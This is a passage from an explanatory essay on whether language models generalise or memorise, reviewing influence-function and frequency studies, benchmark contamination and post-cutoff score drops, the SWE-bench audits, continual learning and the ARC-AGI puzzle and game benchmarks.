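Ruis and colleagues checked their influence scores by removing high-scoring documents from a model's fine-tuning data, which lowered its accuracy more than removing random ones. They did not repeat this check on pre-training data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on pre-training, using small GPT-2-style models. They trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences containing a chosen fact or grammatical pattern. If only the first model learned the fact or pattern, they checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences.

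For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were ones the researchers had removed, compared with at most 35% for facts. With a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connected (Paris but not France, for example), and only 19% mentioned both. Influence functions can therefore miss documents that state a fact, so a model may have relied on a document containing the answer even if none appears near the top of the ranking.

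The same experiment suggests that a model may not always need the documents that state a fact to answer correctly. The full Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the facts that its training data supported. After a filter removed sentences linking the two names in each fact, the retrained model failed on only 261 of them. Some links probably survived in wordings that the filter missed, and the model may have guessed other answers from related facts.

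Other tracing methods can give different rankings, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one kind may give an incomplete picture. Checking the rankings by retraining takes a lot of computation even for studies of grammar, and it took about 5,700 hours of processor time in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026).

### Counting words in the training data

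An approach that needs less computation is to count how often relevant phrases appear together. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) paired phrases from questions with related phrases from their answers, then counted the documents in the Pile that contained both. If 1,000 documents contained "capital of France" and 300 of those also contained "Paris", the estimated probability of "Paris" given the question would be 0.3. The paper compared these estimates with the probabilities from the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. A strong correlation meant that a model's answers followed the frequencies in its training data.

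The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, at above 0.35, and it grew with model size. It was weaker for the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark, and insignificant for translation and for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Larger models also produced more translations with pairs of phrases that didn't appear together in any training document. The translation result is good evidence of generalisation, because the models translated better as their output moved further from the training data. The mathematics result is much weaker evidence, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, and a model that cannot do a task may also fail to follow the frequencies in its data.

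Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that a model did better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared more often in its training data. They asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights trained on the Pile, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, average accuracy was 36%, but accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of numbers than on the least common tenth. GPT-J scored over 20 points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times.

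Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so frequency may not account for the whole gap. The gap was much smaller where the model did well. On addition problems, average accuracy was 88% and the gap was 17 points. When converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, the model was nearly perfect after eight examples and the gap almost vanished. GPT-J seems to have had a usable procedure for the easy tasks and little more than scattered knowledge for multiplication. These findings do not contradict those of Ruis and colleagues, because models can learn a procedure and still carry it out better on familiar material, as the results on altered tasks suggest.

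In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much training data models need to cover rare material. They studied models that connect images with text, and counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in the training data. Developers call a test "zero-shot" if the model gets no examples of the task beforehand, but its training data may have contained many pictures of the same things. The study found that each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of training examples by the same factor. If going from 1,000 pictures of a bird species to 10,000 added ten points, for example, the next ten points would require 100,000 pictures.

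This supports Chollet's claim that developers cannot cover everything by adding data, at least for rare things. But naming a bird species is closer to recalling a fact than to calculating a slope. A model needs some training data on each species, whereas one good procedure for slopes works for every pair of points.

### Procedures and templates

Ruis and colleagues' findings count against the claim that models look up answers. They also count against Chollet's argument from coverage, if the "close variants" he says a model can solve are only problems with nearly the same numbers. As Ruis and colleagues conclude, developers probably do not need to include every case in the training data if the data shows a wide range of procedures.

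But Chollet's more careful charge is that models fill in stored templates, and "procedural knowledge" is largely another name for those templates. The formula for a slope is a template, and all 20 slope questions required the models to fill it in with new numbers. The models may have built the template from many documents in different forms, which is more than copying, but Chollet already accepts that models compress what they read into reusable pieces. None of the questions required a procedure that was missing from the training data.

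The correlations also mostly held only within a task. Documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with linear equations, so the study found little sign of a general reasoning skill that the model could apply to unfamiliar kinds of problem. Code is a possible exception because it influenced all the tasks, and Ruis and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of data that teach several tasks at once. A stronger test would use a problem whose parts appear in separate documents and whose full solution appears in none. To confirm this, researchers would need to search all of the training data, which outsiders cannot do even for the Command R models because Cohere has not published the data.

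Answers from current reasoning models are even harder to trace. Grosse, Ruis and their colleagues examined only pre-training data, and neither group studied a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Such a model learns partly from its own successful attempts at problems, so some of its abilities may not come from any human-written document.

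## Problems and facts that appeared after training

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, but they often know roughly when it ends. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date of the latest material in the data, and a problem written after that date cannot have been in it. Researchers therefore compare a model's scores on either side of the cutoff:

drop = score on older problems − score on newer problems of equal difficulty

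Suppose a model solves 80% of last year's contest problems and 50% of this year's, and people find the two contests equally hard. The 50% is the better estimate of how well the model solves problems whose answers it hasn't seen, and the 30-point gap is evidence that it had memorised some of last year's answers.

This design also tests Chollet's argument from change, because the world has changed between the training cutoff and the questions. But a recent date does not make a task novel in the strict sense, since a newly published equation may require a centuries-old method. New facts are different, because a model cannot work out through skill alone who won an election held after its training.

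### Newly written problems

Chollet dismissed GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a memorisation benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by commissioning 1,205 new problems in the same style, written without help from any language model. They kept the new set, GSM1k, unpublished and matched it to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers. When they hid one new problem among four old ones, people picked it out 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people working against the clock solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old, so the new set was no harder.

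The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model scored lower, and models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to drop further. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models hardly dropped at all. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop. Its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think that a strong enough model learns the arithmetic even if it has seen the test. Memorised answers therefore explain only a small part of the scores, but memorised templates could explain much of the rest, because the new problems needed the same few kinds of calculation.

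Scores dropped more on programming contest problems. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) sorts problems by release date, starting in May 2023. A DeepSeek base model with 33 billion weights solved about 60% of the May problems from the site LeetCode and almost none of the September ones. Each month's sample is small, but other models' scores dropped too. Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems released up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones.

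In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school contest. They ranked each model's score among those of the human contestants to allow for differences in difficulty between the years. Many models did 10 to 20 percentage points better on the 2024 edition than their 2025 results predicted, and one did about 40 points better. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest that is less likely to be in training data. Balunovic and colleagues also found that 8 of the 30 AIME problems for 2025 had appeared online in a similar form before the contest.

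The hardest school contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), asks for full proofs, and its organisers vet the problems for originality. In Balunovic and colleagues' test, GPT-5 earned 16 of the 42 points on the 2025 problems, three short of a bronze medal. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI earned 35 that year, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). In July 2026, models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) earned all 42. GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that the companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and that seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them scored 42.

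Memorised answers cannot account for these results. By the strict definition, many olympiad problems are new combinations of known techniques. But the solver has to find the combination, and very few of the world's best young mathematicians do so for all six problems. A model that only filled in one stored template, as in Patel's problem about the ages of 30 students, would make little progress.

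Mathematics contests are now too easy to separate the best models, so the MathArena team has retired them and writes new questions each month from recent research papers, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.5% of the August 2026 questions correctly, 91.5% of September's and 90.4% of October's. In August, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem. The models could run programs but had no internet access, because a search might have found the paper with the answer. Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent. In a separate test that requires computer-checkable proofs, the best model, Opus 5.5, scored 47.2%, so the leading models can still fail at new mathematics when the required form of answer is demanding.

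### Why a drop can mislead

Models do not always score lower on problems published after their training cutoff. *InteractBench* (2026) tested six model configurations on programming problems from different years and found only gradual changes. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline on the newest exams. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), however, 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their cutoffs than on the whole collection, although the largest drop was only about 4%. Older cases may have leaked into training, but changes in medical knowledge could also lower scores, because a model that learned last year's treatment may give the wrong answer this year even if no cases leaked.

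*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a model can appear to have seen outcomes in training when it has not. The study compared five leading models' forecasts of real events with those of a crowd. It measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Every event was decided at least 30 days after the model's training cutoff, so no outcome could have leaked into training. Yet four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier events than on the later ones, a pattern researchers usually read as a sign of leakage. The models did better on the earlier events because their knowledge of the world was less out of date.

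Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate the two causes. Unless we know how well a model would have done on the older questions without leakage, the same scores fit any amount of leakage, from none to the maximum possible. A steady score doesn't rule out leakage either, because leakage could be hiding a real weakness.

Researchers have suggested testing for leaked outcomes by looking for a sudden jump in Brier score at the training cutoff, because knowledge goes stale gradually, whereas outcomes stop leaking on a particular date. To check this method, they trained two copies of a Qwen model on 95 million tokens that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The training data was the same except that the documents stated the outcomes for only one copy. The Brier score jumped by 0.052 for the copy trained on the outcomes and by 0.012 for the other, which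 was within the range of chance.

On LiveCodeBench, the method found jumps of 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each at the model's own cutoff. On forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump for four newer models when they compared them with models from other companies. A more sensitive comparison, with forecasts that models related to GPT-5.5 had made before the events, did find a jump for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. Zhang and Stadie warn that their tests would miss small effects, so the other models may still have them.

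Even a vague memory of an event can distort a model's forecast of it. Suppose an honest forecast would be 0.5 and the event happened, for a squared error of 0.25. If half-remembered news moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 0.75, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.0625. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found that nearly all of one system's apparent ability to rank stocks came from information dated after the forecasts were supposed to have been made. On legal cases, leaked knowledge made almost no difference. Tests in which a model "predicts" past events are therefore poor evidence that it can cope with a changing world.

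### The end of SWE-bench Verified

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of whether a model could repair real software. It consists of 500 tasks from public Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fault was repaired, and it passes the task if its own repair satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

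OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. In one, the hidden tests called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. A model that passed none of the faulty tasks could score at most about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

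A model could pass some faulty tasks if it had memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that version 4.1 of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

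OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks, some of which have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. The audits show that a score near the top of either benchmark reflects recall, luck and faults in the tests as well as programming skill, but they don't show that models are bad at programming.

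Finding a test question in the training data does not establish how much it helped the model. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) tested this by inserting five copies of test sets early in the training of several models. Scores rose sharply, then fell back to the level of models trained without the copies as training continued. After post-training, a gap of more than 2% reappeared in all but one case, reaching 4% for the smallest model, so some trace of the test sets had survived the later training.

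### Keeping facts up to date

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how quickly language models go out of date. They trained one model on text from before 2018 and another on the same amount of text that included the test period, then had both predict text from 2018 and 2019. The first model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was up to 16% higher. The gap grew as the test text became more recent. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, but updating the model on new articles as they arrived reduced it.

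Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) later found a similar decline in question answering. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, they generated forecasting questions from each day's news, and models became less accurate as the questions moved further past their training. Giving the models earlier news articles raised their scores but did not stop the decline. Zhang and Stadie's work suggests that leaked outcomes may have inflated the scores on older questions, so the true decline could be smaller.

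Retrieval works much better when somebody has already written down the answer. A harness with retrieval searches the web or a set of documents and puts what it finds in the prompt. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 questions, many with answers that change over time. By their strict standard, it got fewer than 30% right from memory and about three-quarters right when its prompt included search results. The weights had not changed, because the model could already extract an answer from a passage and lacked only the information.

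Retrieval helps only if the model detects that its knowledge is out of date and the search finds the right page. Each lookup also fills only one gap. If a programming library changes 40 of its functions, looking up one doesn't update the model on the other 39, and a model that writes code from its training may not check any of them.

Renewed pre-training can update this kind of background knowledge. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, one copy of the Qwen model was trained on recent documents about the topics, none of which contained the outcomes. Its forecasts had a Brier error 0.036 lower than the original model's, so it had learned something useful from the documents. Training is less efficient for single facts. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* that models learned new facts poorly from further training on a text. Training on many different wordings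 of each fact worked better, and retrieval worked better still.

Developers can update a model without retraining it from scratch. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on 114 successive monthly snapshots of the web. By mixing older data with the new, they nearly matched complete retraining with 2.6 times less computation.

### Whether a model must learn on the job

Patel changed his emphasis in the year after his interview with Chollet. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he argued that the main obstacle was that models do not get better at a job with practice. He had spent many hours trying to get them to rewrite transcripts and choose clips for his podcast. Their first attempts were passable, but a human assistant who started at the same level would have learned his preferences over six months. He compared this to teaching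 the saxophone by letting a student try once, then giving the next beginner written notes on what went wrong. He wrote that a model may pick up his taste during a session but loses it when the session ends.

David Silver, who led development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton gave a broader version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers will soon have used up the best human data, and that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people know. They want agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep whether its advice was working. In his interview with Patel later that year, Sutton said that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, so it cannot detect an unexpected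 outcome and correct itself.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but who will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. Sutskever expects a very capable system to resemble a bright teenager who knows little at first and learns each job after starting it. He is describing how efficiently a system learns, which Chollet calls intelligence and which a perfect IMO score does not measure.

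Amodei, by contrast, argues that broad training and a long context may be enough. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read, so a model can study a large file of a firm's past work before every task. Harnesses such as the one in *Memento-Skills* can keep notes from one task to the next. Developers also replace their models often. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that the best model's overall score on their current mathematics tests rose from just under 20% to 80.6% in a year, though no individual model learned anything during use.

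This reply is strong for skills that many customers want, because developers can collect examples and train the next model on them. It's weaker for Patel's podcast, because the next model will be better at editing in general but won't know which jokes he likes to keep unless somebody tells it. In Chollet's terms, the developers do the adapting, but only to changes they know about, and they will never hear of most local ones.

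Patel's saxophone comparison also has a weakness. A description of how to move the lips and fingers leaves out most of what a player needs, but a podcast transcript is already text. Two hundred edited transcripts in the prompt would show a model much that Patel could not put into instructions. Whether that would match six months of practice has to be tested, and the answer probably differs from job to job. Programming suits this approach unusually well because the code and its history record much of what a new colleague would have to learn.

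### Why developers do not simply keep training

If a model could update its weights after every correction, it would need fewer notes. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989 after training a small network on sums that included a one, such as 4 + 1, and then on sums that included a two. The network quickly lost its ability to do the first set of sums as it learned the second.

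A model with two weights, a and b, shows why this happens. Its output is a·x + b·y, and both weights start at zero.

1. It learns that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Training raises both weights equally, to a = 1 and b = 1.
2. It then learns that (1, 0) should give 3. Only a affects this answer, so training raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1.
3. The model now gives 3 + 1 = 4 for the first input, although the correct answer is still 2.

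The model can fit both facts, for example with a = 3 and b = −1. Training on the new fact alone doesn't steer it to those values, because the new data doesn't penalise errors on the old fact. Training does reach them if the developers mix the old example back in, which is called replay. Li, Armandpour and colleagues used replay for the same reason. It is practical for a developer with the original data and plenty of computing power, but much harder for a model meant to learn from each conversation as it happens.

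Another approach is to change fewer weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a model a large table of memory slots, of which it reads only a few for any input. To teach it a new fact, they updated only the slots that it read much more for that fact than for ordinary text. They then tested the model on general-knowledge questions it had been able to answer before the training. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, but by only 11% after sparse updating, which taught it as many new facts.

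That is a large improvement, but an 11% loss would still be serious if it recurred with every batch of lessons. The experiment also tested single facts, which retrieval already handles well, rather than the gradual improvement at a job that Patel wants. Such tests also omit other problems with learning from users, such as deciding which corrections are right and keeping one client's information from reaching another. Test-time training avoids some of these problems because it updates the weights for a single task and then usually discards the changes, but the model then loses what it learned.

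How much this matters depends on what has changed. In the office that handles 200 kinds of form, a frozen model can deal with new copies of the old forms, and probably with a redesigned form that combines familiar calculations. When the tax authority introduces a new form, the model needs the instructions, which a web search will usually find. If the authority rewrites the whole tax code, a newly trained model may do better than one that has to look up every rule. But no public document explains how the local inspector reads an ambiguous clause, and the staff learn this over months of having forms sent back. The model can keep notes on whatever the staff can put into words, but it can acquire the rest only by learning from the returned forms itself and keeping what it learns. Chollet's argument from change still holds for this unwritten knowledge.

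## Puzzles and games designed to be new to the model

Chollet tried to get closer to a novel task by inventing puzzles whose rules appear nowhere else. He published the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he and Knoop founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and a set of games, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026.

### A different rule in every puzzle

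*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 share. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of grids. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result.

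People write the puzzles by hand and give each one a different rule, so memorising the solution to one helps little with the next. The rules draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as objects, counting and symmetry, which children have by about the age of four. A model should therefore gain little from being trained on more text than other models. The foundation withholds the puzzles used for official scores. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which could leak because the puzzles pass through the companies' servers. It tests competition entries on a fully private set. Each set has 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

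Here is an invented puzzle in the same format, much smaller than most real ones. Digits stand for colours, 0 is an empty cell, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2200 / 2000 / 0003 / 0100 | 2200 / 2000 / 0000 / 0000 |
| Pair 2 | 5000 / 0033 / 0033 / 0000 | 0000 / 0033 / 0033 / 0000 |
| Pair 3 | 4400 / 0000 / 0777 / 0000 | 0000 / 0000 / 0777 / 0000 |
| Test | 9000 / 9900 / 0004 / 0604 | ? |

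At least four rules fit pair 1: keep colour 2, keep the shape in the top-left corner, erase single cells, or keep the largest shape. Pair 2 rules out the first two, because it contains no colour 2 and the shape in its corner disappears. In pair 3 a shape of two cells disappears, so the rule does more than erase single cells. Keeping the largest shape fits all three pairs and gives 9000 / 9900 / 0000 / 0000 for the test.

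A model that understands shapes and sizes already has the concepts this rule uses, but it still has to work out the rule from the pairs. ARC-AGI-2 makes that search longer by requiring several steps or rules that depend on one another. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people spend about 30 seconds on an average puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

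The foundation describes the puzzles as easy for people, but one person usually can't solve all of those in ARC-AGI-2. The foundation kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. The average test-taker scored 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%.

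### From GPT-3 to o3

In their June 2024 interview, Patel asked Chollet whether a score of 80% within a year would mean language models were on track for AGI. Chollet doubted this would happen and said he would want to know how the model had done it. If its developers had trained it on millions or billions of similar puzzles, he would still call that memorisation. To change his mind, he needed to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new to it.

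The scores up to then supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, although each generation of models had improved greatly on other tests. The program that won a 2020 contest scored about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted. The best language-model entry that Patel could cite scored 35%. It had trained on millions of generated puzzles and also updated its weights for each test puzzle. Chollet said it would have scored 1% or 2% without those updates.

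Six months later, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 passed 80%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), in which Chollet gives his analysis, reports results at two levels of computing:

| Test set | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
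| Public, 400 puzzles | 6 | 82.8% | $167 |
| Public, 400 puzzles | 1,024 | 91.5% | $1,900 |

(The costs are estimates based on the price of a later model.)

On the semi-private set, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both levels of computing, so the extra money went on more attempts, not longer ones. Using about 170 times as much computing raised the score by 12 points. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would have cost roughly $5.

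Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and said o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. By his own account, then, it had met much of the condition he gave Patel, at least for this kind of puzzle. He still thought that GPT-4 and its predecessors fetched a stored program and applied it. He could only speculate about o3, because OpenAI had not published how it worked, but he thought it built a new program for each puzzle by searching through possible chains of thought. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles.

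The contrast between GPT-4o and o3 is good evidence that larger models and more text were not enough to do well on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the base models of March 2026 do poorly on that benchmark without a chance to reason. But o3's ability to reason at length also came from training, so its success suggests that developers can train a model to adapt, not that adaptation is an alternative to training.

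OpenAI's training data for o3 also included 75% of the public training puzzles, or about 300. The rules allowed this because those puzzles exist to teach the format, but a child taking the test would not have seen 300 examples. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 that was not trained on these puzzles. The model may have scored lower on the semi-private puzzles because it had seen some of the public ones, or because the two sets differed in difficulty. Even the lower scores were far above those of any earlier GPT model.

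### ARC-AGI-2 and practising for the test

Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with heavy computing, and a smart person to score over 95%. When ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025, the leading models scored in the single digits at best. IntuitionLabs, a software firm, describes the success of earlier models as "virtually zero". ARC Prize (2025) reports how models stood in December 2025, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores from June 2026 onwards. In the table, "Model alone" means that no outside software checked or revised the answers.

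| Date | System | Test set | Set-up | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | Private | Specialised system, offline | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | Model alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | Model alone | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
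| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Semi-private | Model alone | 92.5% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | Model alone | 95.8% | – |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | Private | Specialised system, offline | 91.25% | – |

Poetiq, an AI company, built a harness that has the model write a solution, test it and revise it. The competition results show that scores also rose outside the largest commercial systems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the final Grand Prize, with Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model in first place. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which ran an openly available model on four modest graphics processors without internet access and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

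Chollet's warning to Patel about training on similar puzzles applies to these scores. A hidden test set stops a model from memorising the answers, but the hidden puzzles still resemble the public ones in style. *ARC-AGI-3* sets out how a developer could take advantage of this:

1. Ask a model to invent more puzzles in the same style.
2. Have it attempt them, and check the answers automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
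4. Repeat until it has practised on millions of puzzles.

If a model practised enough, most of the hidden puzzles would be close to one it had solved in training, so it would have little left to work out. Chollet, Knoop and their co-workers believe that something like this has happened with both versions, though they can't tell whether the developers intended it or how much it raised the scores.

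The evidence comes from the written reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received its puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet it wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC's own displays use those colours for those numbers. Nothing about the number 3 suggests green, so the model must have learned the code from ARC material in its training data.

This shows that the model recognised the test, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model solved the puzzles. The public program code shows which colour goes with which number, and knowing that doesn't reveal the rule of a hidden puzzle. Heavy practice is the more serious possibility, and its effect depends on what the model learns from it. As in the world of a hundred operations, a model trained on millions of grid puzzles may have learned the common parts and which to try first, but it would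 still have to combine them for each hidden puzzle. In Chollet's terms, much of that skill would come from practice supplied by the developers, and it might be of little use outside coloured grids. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, so a system can evidently solve many of the puzzles without the broad knowledge of a large language model.

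### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 possible colours. Depending on the game, the player may be able to press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys and flowers, and their designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. In its tests, the foundation tells the model only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

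In one public game, known by the code cd82, the screen shows a container, some paint and a target pattern in the top-left corner. A successful player might proceed like this:

1. Press each key and watch what changes. One key turns the container.
2. Try another key, which dips the container in paint or pours the paint.
3. Notice that the container's position determines which side receives the colour.
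4. Guess that the goal is to reproduce the pattern in the corner.
5. Turn the container first and then dip it, in whatever order of steps reproduces the pattern.

Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. The first level is deliberately easy, and a player may get through it by luck.

The foundation did more to prevent models from practising on the games than it had with the grid puzzles. It set up a small game studio and released only 25 of the 135 games, keeping 55 in a semi-private set and 55 in a fully private one. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. The designers also checked whether games were too similar by comparing the programs needed to play them. Two games failed the check if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This is a useful test of whether games share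 a procedure, but it covers only the games that the designers compared.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation included it only if at least two finished every level on their first encounter. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this criterion, so it doesn't mean that most people finish most of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the published records to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

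### Scoring by actions

A player who tries everything will eventually finish some games, so the foundation also measures how much experience a player needs. It counts every action that affects the game, including exploration, and compares the total with a human baseline. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the first-time players who completed it (the upper of the two middle players if the number is even). Ignoring a cap on the credit for beating the baseline, the score for a completed level is

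level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that uses 20 gets 100%, one that uses 40 gets 25%, and one that uses 100 gets 4%. The test stops a model that has used five times the baseline. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and never finishes level 4. Its score for the game is

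(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) ÷ 15 = 30%

The overall score is the average across games, and a model can score very low even if it has learned a little about each one. For example, a model that finished the first level of every five-level game in three times the baseline number of actions would score only 0.7%.

Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for slow learning, which fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. However, the score counts only interaction with the game. A model can reason for thousands of tokens between two key presses, or run its own calculations, without lowering its score. The score therefore measures how much evidence about the game a player needs, but not how much computation the player uses to interpret it.

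### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did little better with the same harness and test set: GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of these two models playing the public games. AI agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and people then checked the findings.

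The most common failure was to notice what an action did without seeing how it helped reach the goal. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had worked out by step four that one key turned the container, and by step six it had seen what happened with the paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the pattern, and it scored zero.

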